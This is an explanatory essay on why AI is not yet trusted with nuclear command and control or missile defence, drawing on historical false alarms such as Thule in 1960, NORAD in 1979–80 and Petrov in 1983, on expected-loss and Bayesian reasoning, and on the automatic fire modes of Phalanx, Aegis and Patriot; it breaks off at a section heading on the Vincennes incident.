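# Why AI is not yet trusted with nuclear command and control or missile defence

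## Nuclear command, missile defence and the AI already in them

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn a nuclear-armed state of attack, let its leader decide what to do, and carry the leader's orders to the nuclear forces. Missile defence is the separate job of detecting, tracking and trying to destroy missiles in flight, though it uses some of the same equipment. Computers have helped with this kind of work since the 1950s, when the American air-defence network SAGE began using them to turn radar data into aircraft tracks.

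Armed forces now use artificial intelligence for many other tasks. The Pentagon used it for intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war against Iran. Yet no nuclear-armed state says that it lets AI decide on the use of nuclear weapons. One reason people give is that errors must be extremely rare, because one could be catastrophic, and nobody has shown that AI is that reliable. The strength of this argument depends a lot on which part of the system it is applied to.

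### From a launch to an order

The American chain is the best documented. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows it through an imagined Russian first strike. Satellites with infrared sensors would probably detect the attack first, from the heat of the rocket plumes. Large ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere would then pick up the missiles. The United States wants confirmation from independent kinds of sensor, a requirement called dual phenomenology, because something that causes a false alarm in an infrared sensor, such as a solar reflection, should not also cause one on radar.

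Warning centres assess the data, and the military convenes a series of increasingly serious conferences over secure lines. In the early ones, participants evaluate the warning. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, the military convenes a missile attack conference to confirm the details and consider the response. These calls connect the President with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for the nuclear forces.

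Only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase containing the war plans and communications equipment. The President chooses an option and proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him. The Pentagon's command centre then puts the order into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once, including satellite links and very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together to carry it out. An electronic lock is the last barrier on most American weapons.

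All these steps may have to fit into 15 to 30 minutes, the warning time Hays expects for an intercontinental attack. Missiles from submarines, regional missiles and hypersonic weapons could leave only minutes. He does not say how long each step takes, but the President decides late in the sequence and has only the time the other steps leave. As an example with invented figures, if sensing, assessment and convening the conference took eight minutes of a twenty-minute warning, and sending the order and launching took another six, the President would have six minutes to decide.

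That deadline applies only if the leader intends to launch on warning, firing after the sensors detect an attack but before it lands. The US government is deliberately vague about whether it would do so, wait for the first detonations, or absorb the whole attack before retaliating. A government willing to wait could take much longer to decide, provided its forces and communications survived. So the pressure to speed up warning with better software comes partly from the policy of keeping the option to fire early, and only partly from the speed of missiles.

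The whole chain must ensure that the weapons are always usable when the President orders it and never usable otherwise. Officials call this the always/never rule. The chain can therefore fail in two opposite ways, and a change that makes one failure less likely can easily make the other more likely. For example, software that issues warnings more readily will miss fewer real attacks but raise more false alarms.

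### From a launch to an interception

Missile defence also begins with a missile launch and uses some of the same sensors. Infrared satellites and early-warning radars detect the launch. Other radars, on land and on warships, repeatedly measure the missile's position, and software uses these measurements to calculate where the missile is going and where an interceptor could meet it.

The defender then has to tell the warhead from everything around it, which is the hard part. A missile in space may travel with spent rocket stages, debris and decoys, and they all coast along together because there is no air to slow the lighter objects. The defender has to rely on finer differences, such as an object's shape, its temperature or the way it tumbles. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, published a call to industry titled *Space Threat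 Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The stated reason was that existing tools struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects.

Once operators have a target, they or their software must assign an interceptor to it. Interceptors are expensive and scarce. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Military Times, 2026) reports that operators of the Patriot air-defence system have to decide quickly where to use them, and gives this as one reason for the growing interest in AI. After launch, sensors check whether the interceptor hit. If it missed and time remains, the crew can fire again.

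Detection, tracking, discrimination and assignment must all happen within the incoming missile's flight time, minus the time the interceptor needs to reach it. A second shot takes up more of that time. The Defense Innovation Unit's specification requires results to be displayed within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two.

The nuclear chain leads to one decision by one person, who may never have to make it. A missile-defence crew may face dozens of decisions in an afternoon, and a mistake can waste an interceptor, let a warhead through or bring down a friendly aircraft. These mistakes are serious, but less so than a nuclear war, so the case for automation is stronger in missile defence. The two chains are still connected, because early-warning radars serve both and missile-defence radars pass tracks to the warning network. A learned filter installed to help an interceptor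 find its target could therefore affect what a warning officer sees.

### Three kinds of software and three places for a person

Some of the disagreement about whether nuclear systems "already use AI" arises because people use the term for very different things. Rule-based automation follows instructions that people wrote, such as flagging a launch if a plume has a certain brightness and moves in a certain way. Machine learning fits a system to data, so people don't have to write out its behaviour line by line. Engineers show the system thousands of examples of missiles and non-missiles, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its internal numbers until it sorts them well. A language model is a machine-learning system that reads and writes text, and developers can set it up to make plans and use other software.

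Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, count all of these as AI. They write that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, and they associate this with determinism, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. But a trained image classifier can be deterministic too, so determinism is perhaps not quite the right distinction. It matters more that an engineer can read a rule and ask when it would fail, whereas a learned system has no such rule to read, so confidence in it has to come mainly from testing.

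The other distinction is how much control a person has over the system's actions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the specific action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene.

Each of these labels describes one function and is easily applied too broadly. The Defense Innovation Unit wants alerts that can support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", but this requirement does not specify who may fire. A president may also approve every launch personally while relying on software that filters sensor returns without moment-to-moment supervision. In that case, "human in the loop" describes the launch decision but not the filtering it depends on.

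### Where AI stands in NC3 in late 2026

There is little public evidence of how AI is used today in nuclear command and missile defence, and nearly all of it is American. A few accounts identify a system and what it does, but many more describe plans or infer use from contracts and speeches.

Early warning has the longest record of automation. Mishra and Reiner describe it as a rule-based process in which software identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes them to human operators for validation. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (November 2026) similarly describes semi-automated detection and tracking, with people interpreting the result. The first missile-warning radars, which the United States began building in 1957, relied on automated processing to filter cluttered returns, and by the 1970s US warning satellites used automated recognition of infrared signatures.

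Machine learning has some use in this field, though how much is hard to judge. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, but does not mention it being deployed. The software used an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it was a missile. The best example of a named system in use is Pathfinder at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Mishra and Reiner list it under machine learning and report that it lets operators assess threats faster. As they describe it, Pathfinder informs operators but does not declare an attack.

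The Pentagon is still seeking more ambitious fusion of missile data, and bids for the Defense Innovation Unit's project closed only on 24 September 2026. The ground software for the warning satellites is also changing. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, plans that by early 2027 a new framework called FORGE will support the squadron that runs the round-the-clock warning mission. However, new software in a warning system does not necessarily use machine learning.

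Outside early warning, cybersecurity is the use of AI with the firmest backing. Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts of military AI, name it as an area where work on AI in NC3 has continued. It also fits the military's priorities. Admiral Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026 that he had deliberately put cyber first among five threats, and that his command needed to detect when a sophisticated intruder was altering network traffic. Machine learning is well suited to spotting odd patterns in traffic. Any claim that AI already does this on nuclear networks, or how much, is an inference from these remarks.

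Mishra and Reiner write that narrow AI tools already support predictive maintenance, monitoring and operator training in nuclear systems. Some probably do, but the research they cite for machine learning in this setting is general work by an Army laboratory. They also write that language-processing programs "could be and often are" applied to diplomatic messages and intelligence reports within NC3. They name no system in either case. They are well informed, but their assertion about language processing is weak evidence for any particular use, and weaker still for the use of modern language models, which are only one kind of language-processing program.

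Strategic Command has declared an interest in AI for decision support, meaning tools that lay out options or predict an opponent's reaction. It told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", a change in tone from the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy, which did not mention AI directly. But Hays finds no explicit American policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. He discusses AI only as a possibility for the final steps, in which the command centre authenticates and sends the order and crews release the weapon.

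Some writers describe the trend more dramatically. The New Republic, in *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, argued from government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements that the AI behind the strikes on Iran was now coming to the nuclear arsenal. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a March 2026 podcast with two former US officials, describes AI as "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning. Both may well be right about the direction, but Scharre and Depp suggest a slower pace, with nuclear operations "taking a back seat" while the Pentagon concentrates on AI for planning, intelligence and office work.

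Much less is public about other nuclear states. Russia inherited from the Soviet Union a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the leadership. Perimeter shows that a state can automate part of nuclear command without machine learning.

The record is similar in missile defence, though with more commercial enthusiasm. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI to sort missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Northrop Grumman and BAE have each partnered with an AI company. Lockheed Martin says in *From Earth to Orbit* that AI helps test the software of its next interceptor, and describes learning from flight data as a later aim. Even these claims, which a manufacturer is making about its own product, stop well short of AI that decides when to shoot.

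### What "not yet trusted" means, and the argument for it

AI is already present in nuclear command and missile defence, but it is "not yet trusted" in the sense that it may not decide on nuclear use, and it may not fire a weapon without a person's approval. "AI" here means systems that learn from data, including language models, because some missile-defence weapons have had automatic firing modes for decades, running on rules that people wrote. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, has made the question of automatic fire more pressing.

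The argument from reliability for withholding that authority has five premises.

1. A failure in these functions could be extremely costly.
2. So failure must be extremely rare.
3. Before anyone grants a system the authority, someone must demonstrate that its failures are that rare.
4. Nobody has demonstrated this for AI.
5. Requiring a person to approve what the AI proposes does not fully close the gap.

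The second premise follows from the first through expected loss. If a failure would cause a loss of C, and a society will accept an expected loss of at most L a year, then the yearly probability of failure can be at most L/C. As C grows to the scale of a nuclear war, this limit falls towards zero. Most of the dispute is about what to count in C, because both missed attacks and false alarms can cause harm, and slow or confused human decisions may carry risks that a machine would reduce.

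The third premise is separate from the second because a system might fail only once in ten thousand years without anyone being able to know it. The argument therefore rests on a lack of evidence that AI is reliable, not on a claim that it is unreliable, and better evidence could answer it. The fifth premise addresses the obvious reply that AI need not be very reliable if a person checks its work. Hays thinks such checks often fail under time pressure, overload and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

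The argument is also much stronger for some functions than for others. Hays sorts possible uses of AI in NC3 by risk. He rates maintenance scheduling, equipment monitoring and training simulators as low risk, and tools that route messages or rank information for commanders as medium risk. High-risk uses include launch without human authorisation and threat assessments by opaque models that drive a decision to launch on warning. The first premise is hardly true of a maintenance scheduler, so the rest of the argument barely applies. The difficult cases are in the middle and at the sensor end of the chain, where a tool has no authority to act but may still largely determine what the person with authority believes.

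## What a false alarm costs and what a missed attack costs

The "always" half of the always/never rule has to hold even after an attack has destroyed many of the sensors, headquarters and radio links. Elise Rowan, in a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015), lists several events covered by the "never" half, including an accidental detonation, an unauthorised launch, a launch caused by a malfunction, and a launch that the President orders on false information. Locks, codes and two-person rules give little protection against a mistaken order, because everyone who carries it out is following procedure. Protection has to come from accurate warning and from the judgement of the people who receive the warning.

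### Why reducing one error tends to raise the other

Safety and reliability conflict even inside a single bomb. Each safety switch makes an accidental detonation less likely, but it is also one more part that might fail when a crew needs the weapon. Rowan writes that in the early decades Americans cared more about whether the weapons would work than whether they were safe. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. On one, three of the four safety switches failed, and only the fourth prevented a detonation.

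In a warning system, the balance between false alarms and missed attacks usually depends on a threshold. Someone has to decide how closely a hot spot detected by an infrared satellite must resemble a rocket plume before the system raises an alarm. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the report of a US Senate inquiry, explained that other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar infrared signals. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming operators with irrelevant detections, and the senators called this balance a continuing problem.

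In 1979 and the first half of 1980, US command posts held 3,703 routine conferences, about seven a day, about harmless detections or changes to the sensors. They held another 147 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Four events reached the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brings in officials as senior as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None led to a missile attack conference with the President. There was no attack in this period, so people had to dismiss all of the thousands of signals produced by a system tuned to miss nothing.

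A stricter threshold would cut that number but miss more real launches. Only better evidence reduces both errors. It could come from a sharper sensor, another sensor that works differently, or software that is better at telling missiles from other hot objects. This is the main attraction of machine learning in early warning. Agahi suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier missiles and scan sensor readings for patterns that point to faulty equipment. Whoever installs such software still has to choose its threshold, and that choice depends on how much harm each error would do.

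### When an alarm justifies action

Suppose a leader who has seen a warning puts the probability of a real attack at p. Let C_F be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and C_M the cost of not acting on a real attack. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_M. Acting is the better choice when

p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F,

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

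How likely an attack must be before a leader should act depends only on how bad the two errors are relative to each other. If acting on a false alarm would be as bad as failing to act on a real attack, the leader should act when an attack is more likely than not. If it would be 99 times as bad, the leader should act only when the probability of an attack is above 99%.

C_M is what the country loses by not having fired. It excludes most of the destruction from the attack, because launching missiles does not stop the warheads already on their way. It includes the missiles that the attack destroys in their silos, perhaps the means of sending an order at all, and whatever deterrence rested on the threat of a prompt reply. A country with missile submarines at sea would keep much of its ability to retaliate, so its C_M is smaller than that of a country with all its weapons on land. C_F is the loss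 from a nuclear war that the country itself starts. A country with survivable submarines should therefore be very close to certain that it is under attack before it launches.

The same rule can justify minor precautions on very weak evidence. During the Cold War, the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept bomber crews near their aircraft so that they could escape an attack. Starting the engines for a false alarm wastes some fuel and disrupts the crews' sleep, while failing to respond to a real attack means losing the bombers. If losing the bombers is 999 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, SAC should start the engines whenever the chance of attack exceeds one in a thousand. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), a U.S. Department of Defense memo to President Carter, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained that SAC took these steps even when it knew that the data were ambiguous.

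Such precautions can still carry a less obvious risk, because the other side may notice them. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reporters asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether an American alert might alarm Soviet duty officers and start a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

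Launch on warning makes a false alarm more dangerous because commanders can recall bombers but not ballistic missiles, even if the next radar sweep shows no attack. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting, since it compares acting now with not acting at all. A leader who waits may lose weapons but will soon have more evidence, and will know for certain if warheads land. Launching at once therefore requires stronger evidence of an attack, provided that enough forces would survive to retaliate later. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that the United States and Russia each keep hundreds of warheads ready to fire within minutes of an order, and that both presidents can choose to retaliate before an attack is confirmed.

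### How much an alarm proves

The rule needs a value for p, and no sensor can supply it alone. It also depends on the base rate, which is how likely an attack was before the alarm. Take an imaginary warning system that detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 hours without an attack, or roughly once a year. Suppose that in peacetime the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million, which works out at about one attack every 114 years. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

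P(attack given an alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%.

In 100 million such hours, there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms in the remaining hours, so only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real.

Now suppose a crisis is so severe that the chance of an attack within the hour is 1%. In a million such hours there would be 10,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 9,900. The 990,000 hours without an attack would produce 99 false alarms. An alarm would now mean a 99% chance of attack, although the sensor and its error rates are the same.

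In the peacetime case, raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% hardly helps, because the chance that an alarm is real stays at about 1%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more, but for an alarm to mean a 90% chance of attack, the rate would have to fall to about one false alarm in nine million hours, or one in a thousand years.

Adding a second sensor is a more practical remedy, and the calculation shows why the United States wants confirmation from different kinds of sensor. The table assumes that the second sensor has the same error rates as the first, fails for unrelated reasons, and is positioned to detect the attack.

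| Chance of attack before the alarm | One sensor gives an alarm | The second also gives one | The second shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million (peacetime) | 1% | 99% | 0.01% |
| 1% (severe crisis) | 99% | over 99.99% | 50% |

The most worrying figure is the 50% chance that, in a severe crisis, a satellite alarm would be real even if the radar screen were blank. The radar misses one attack in a hundred, and it might be missing this one. In peacetime, a blank screen is enough to dismiss the alarm.

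Even the 99% figures may be too high. Forces move and hold exercises during a crisis, so there is more activity that sensors could mistake for an attack. If this made false alarms ten times as common, the chance of attack after a single alarm in the crisis example would be 91%. The starting probability is also a judgement rather than a measurement, since no state has ever launched a nuclear missile attack.

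All this applies to any warning system, with or without AI. If a screen shows "99%", its designers may mean that the system detects 99% of attacks or that 99% of its alarms are real, and in peacetime these are very different claims. Machine learning can hide the assumption about the base rate. If engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and harmless objects and do not correct for this, its scores will start from a 50% chance that any object is a missile. Engineers could instead let the software estimate the base rate from intelligence reports, but then if it misjudged the political situation, the meaning of every alarm would change.

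### 1960: the Moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up the Moon and reported a massive Soviet missile attack. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the system gave a certainty of 99.9%.

Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, records that the original requirement called for a network that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. The design paired huge scanning radars, which would detect missiles, with tracking radars, which would follow individual objects and reduce the number of false alarms. Together they were supposed to detect 99% of raids. Then the Pentagon capped the budget, and the Air Force put detection first, opening the Thule station with only scanning radars. The station reached its initial operating capability on 1 October 1960, four days before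 the alarm, and did not have a tracking radar until July 1961.

Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* recounts that officers at NORAD had to confirm the alert before contacting President Eisenhower, and they called Greenland to check. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular account, says the senior officer on duty, Air Marshal Slemon, already had doubts. The computer could not predict where the missiles would land, and the alert showed far more of them than American intelligence believed the Soviet Union had. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, and the attack might have killed him.

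Some of this account is wrong. In it, Slemon notices that the radar in Alaska could not confirm the attack, but by Ray's dates that radar was not working until 1961. So there was no second radar site to consult, and people had to judge the report by whether it made sense. The National Security Archive says only that they quickly understood it to be false.

### 1979: a test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers began showing a mass Soviet attack and, as designed, sent the same picture to SAC and the Pentagon's command centre. The attack was a test scenario that had got into the live warning display, but NORAD's staff could not tell at first that it was false. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference. The fullest official account of the incident is a secret report from Brown to Carter, which Odom passed up through the White House with *NORAD False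 Alarm* (1979).

Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within sixty seconds because they received some satellite and radar data directly rather than through NORAD's computers. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed nothing. Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, measured from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment. By then, ten fighters and the President's airborne command post had taken off, though the President was not aboard.

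Accounts disagree about whether the alarm affected nuclear forces. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings, and Kimball (2019), writing on the fortieth anniversary, reports that bombers and missiles were on full alert. Brown told Carter that commanders had ordered no higher alert for any nuclear forces. He had reason to sound reassuring, but he was writing in secret within two weeks of the event, so his account is probably more reliable.

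The exact cause remains unclear. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the common story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. In its account, software for testing the new computers somehow sent a simulated attack to the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had previously asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money. After the false alarm, it got a test facility away from the live system, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

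Brown assured Carter that a new rule about connecting the test computer had eliminated any chance of a repeat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) shows that test data passed as real twice more within four months. On 5 March 1980, software at a new radar site matched a simulated target to a real one. The next day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors at once, partly because they knew tests were under way. But the new rule covered only one way that test data could pass as real, and these two faults differed from each other and probably from the one in November.

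### 1980: random twos

Three months later, a computer chip worth less than fifty cents caused a longer alarm. To check that its lines to the other command posts were working, NORAD continuously sent them messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip was in the equipment that prepared these messages, and when it failed, it began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screens showed no attack because they got their data by another route, and NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending.

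The errors first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and another command post's showed 9,000. Nobody took any action beyond opening a technical investigation. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, has pieced together from the declassified records what followed on 3 June:

- At 2:25 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first reading, SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines.
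- At 2:28 NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. SAC's display cleared and the crews shut down their engines, but at 2:31 the display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles.
- At 2:39, after 200 missiles had appeared on the Pentagon's display as well, the duty officer there convened a conference. NORAD judged the data false a minute later.
- At 2:49 he nevertheless raised it to a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.
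- The conference ended at 2:57 and SAC's alert at 2:58, 33 minutes after the first false reading.

Hart and Goldwater found that everyone had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The senators accepted that the duty officer had raised the conference to a higher level to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation much too generous. He sees no good reason why the officers could not have ended the incident earlier, and thinks they were following checklists that did not include the possibility that the machine was wrong.

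He also asks what would have happened if the screen had shown a sophisticated AI system's assessment instead of a number. Random twos were fairly easy to recognise as a fault. A machine-learning system might show a false but coherent attack and send the same picture to every command post. Calling NORAD would not help much if nobody there knew how the system had produced that picture.

On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was running the equipment in the same configuration to reproduce it. New software meant to catch the error did not immediately do so. SAC's crews started their engines again, and SAC did not end its alert for 17 minutes, although NORAD had declared almost at once that it had no confidence in the displays. The cost rule gives SAC some excuse, since starting engines does little harm if the alarm is false. But once operators know that a machine is producing random attack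 warnings, another warning from it is hardly evidence of an attack, so Podvig is probably right that the alert went on too long.

The repairs made a false alert less likely but would have added some delay in a real attack. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors. Brown also worried about missed attacks, and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of erroneous data.

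One of these alarms may have come within a minute of reaching the President. According to Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning reporting first about 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to wake Carter when another call told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection follows Gates in dating this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better because the alarm on 3 June began at about 2:25 a.m. A later National Security Archive headline also quotes Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, as saying he had listened to the June conference call the night before.

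### 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported that the United States had launched a missile from Montana, and then others, up to five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think sunlight was the most likely cause of the false alarm. Soviet designers had chosen an orbit from which the satellite viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the background light. Near the equinox, however, the Sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up. High clouds would then have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor, producing a bright flash much like a missile's plume. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.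 This fix supports the sunlight explanation.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had to judge whether the warning was valid. He reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, and told his superiors that the alarm was false. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time tuning the warning system, and says that it went into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he trusted the ground radars more than the satellite system, and they showed nothing unusual. But the radars could not have detected missiles until they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes after the satellite's warning, and Petrov had to decide before then. There is no Soviet counterpart to the American reports, so much of this account rests on his own recollection.

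His reasoning was good but not conclusive. He expected a first strike to be massive, so five missiles were poor evidence of one, but a small attack intended to kill the leadership might have looked much the same. Had the clouds produced two hundred false launch signals instead of five, the number would not have helped him distinguish a false alarm from a real attack.

Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war. The political scientist Nathan Orlando, in an article for the journal *Survival* that RTVI summarised in 2026, writes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported the attack, but this is doubtful. The General Staff may have received the warning automatically, since its officers were apparently already calling Petrov for information. There were also at least three levels of command above his, and each could have recognised the mistake.

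Soviet strategy also seems to have relied on absorbing an attack and then retaliating, not on launch on warning. An alarm that survived every check would at most have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to launch. The forces still would not have launched until there were nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The faster response that the Soviet Union was working towards in the 1980s also depended on detonations.

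1983 was still a dangerous year. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that in November, during a NATO exercise, Soviet forces in East Germany put aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert. Soviet leaders may therefore have thought the chance of attack was high, and nobody can say what they would have done when frightened. Petrov probably removed one source of danger at an early stage, and even if he had failed, a launch would probably have required several more failures.

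### Does catching every alarm mean that the system works?

American officials tended to see the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as evidence that the warning system worked. Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980, and that "the total system worked properly" because people corrected the machine's error. Brzezinski passed on Brown's conclusion that the 1979 alarm had vindicated the system. In a more recent commentary for Warrior Maven, Peter Huessy relied on the senators' report to call claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated.

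Not every false alarm nearly causes a war. In the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers knew within minutes that something was wrong, the precautions they took were reversible, and nobody began preparing an attack.

Officials were less confident in private. In the June 1980 memo, Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation very serious. GAO judged in 1981 that the 1979 and 1980 failures had been preventable, but that sensors could again report false launches because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". In 1985 GAO found that NORAD had dealt with the known causes but that false events had continued.

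The outcomes also depended on timing. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that officers were sceptical from the start in November 1979 because tension was low. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive discusses, argues that the same alarms could have gone much worse during a confrontation, or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles at the time. The calculation above supports his argument, since radars that detect nothing are enough to dismiss an alarm in peacetime but could still leave even odds of a real attack in a severe crisis. False alarms can also reach national leaders. In January 1995 Russian radars mistook a weather rocket launched off Norway for the start of an American attack, and President Yeltsin said that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system.

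The record of false alarms is good evidence that trained people with independent sensors can catch errors in peacetime, but much weaker evidence that they would do so in a crisis. It also does not show that the computers were reliable, since people had to overrule them each time. The decisive evidence in 1979 and 1980 was sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. AI that merges satellite and radar data into one assessment could remove this protection, unless officers can still see what each sensor detected.

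## Automatic fire in missile defence: what is allowed and what has gone wrong

The officers who dealt with the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had several minutes to compare data from different sources. A warship's crew under missile attack may have only seconds, so armed forces have for decades let some defensive weapons fire without human approval. Several air-defence accidents since 1988 show some of what can go wrong when people share the decision to shoot with software.

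### How the automatic modes work

Phalanx is a radar-guided rapid-fire gun that the US Navy and many other navies mount on ships as a last defence. If a missile flies five metres above the sea, a radar fifteen metres up can first detect it at about 25 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives 84 seconds later. A missile three times as fast takes 28 seconds. The gun is effective only over roughly the last 1.5 kilometres, which the slower missile covers in five seconds. Once the crew switches on automatic mode, the gun searches for fast objects heading for the ship, tracks them, opens fire and corrects its aim by following its bullets on radar. The crew can stop it but has very little time to act.

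Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, defends a large area with guided missiles. The crew can activate if-then rules based on an object's speed, height, direction and response to electronic identification. The Navy calls these rules doctrine statements. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings, starting with manual control. In the most automated one, Auto-Special, the computer fires at anything that meets the rules unless the crew intervenes.

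Patriot, the US Army's truck-mounted system against aircraft and missiles, offers a similar choice. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it. Israel's Iron Dome, built against short-range rockets, calculates where each rocket will land so crews can ignore those heading for open ground. Soldiers normally approve launches, though public accounts differ on how much the system can do without them.

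American policy allows these modes. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, last revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before anyone develops or fields them. It exempts from this review weapons that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided an operator supervises the weapons and they do not select people as targets.

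The exemption is easiest to defend for a weapon like Phalanx. Very few things look like a missile diving at a ship from a kilometre away, the gun can only do harm within a small area, and the crew can keep it switched off until there is a threat. If it fails to fire in time, many sailors may die. The exemption is harder to defend for weapons with a longer range. A missile that reaches a hundred kilometres may have dozens of aircraft within range, nearly all of them harmless, while an airliner will seldom come within the kilometre and a half that a gun can reach.

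Most automation in missile defence is rule-based, and machine learning has only a minor role. Defense One (2025) reports that some parts of missile defence, such as warning of targets, already have AI elements. The record of automatic fire is therefore good evidence about letting machines decide when to fire, but only indirect evidence about machine learning.

The rules for an automatic weapon can apply to a case their writers never thought of. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi missile flew towards a group of allied ships, and the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, clouds of metallised strips that confuse a missile's radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, the *Jarrett*, was in an automatic mode. It followed its rules correctly when it locked on to the chaff and fired, but several rounds struck the *Missouri*. Nobody was seriously hurt.

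### Vincennes: good data, misread

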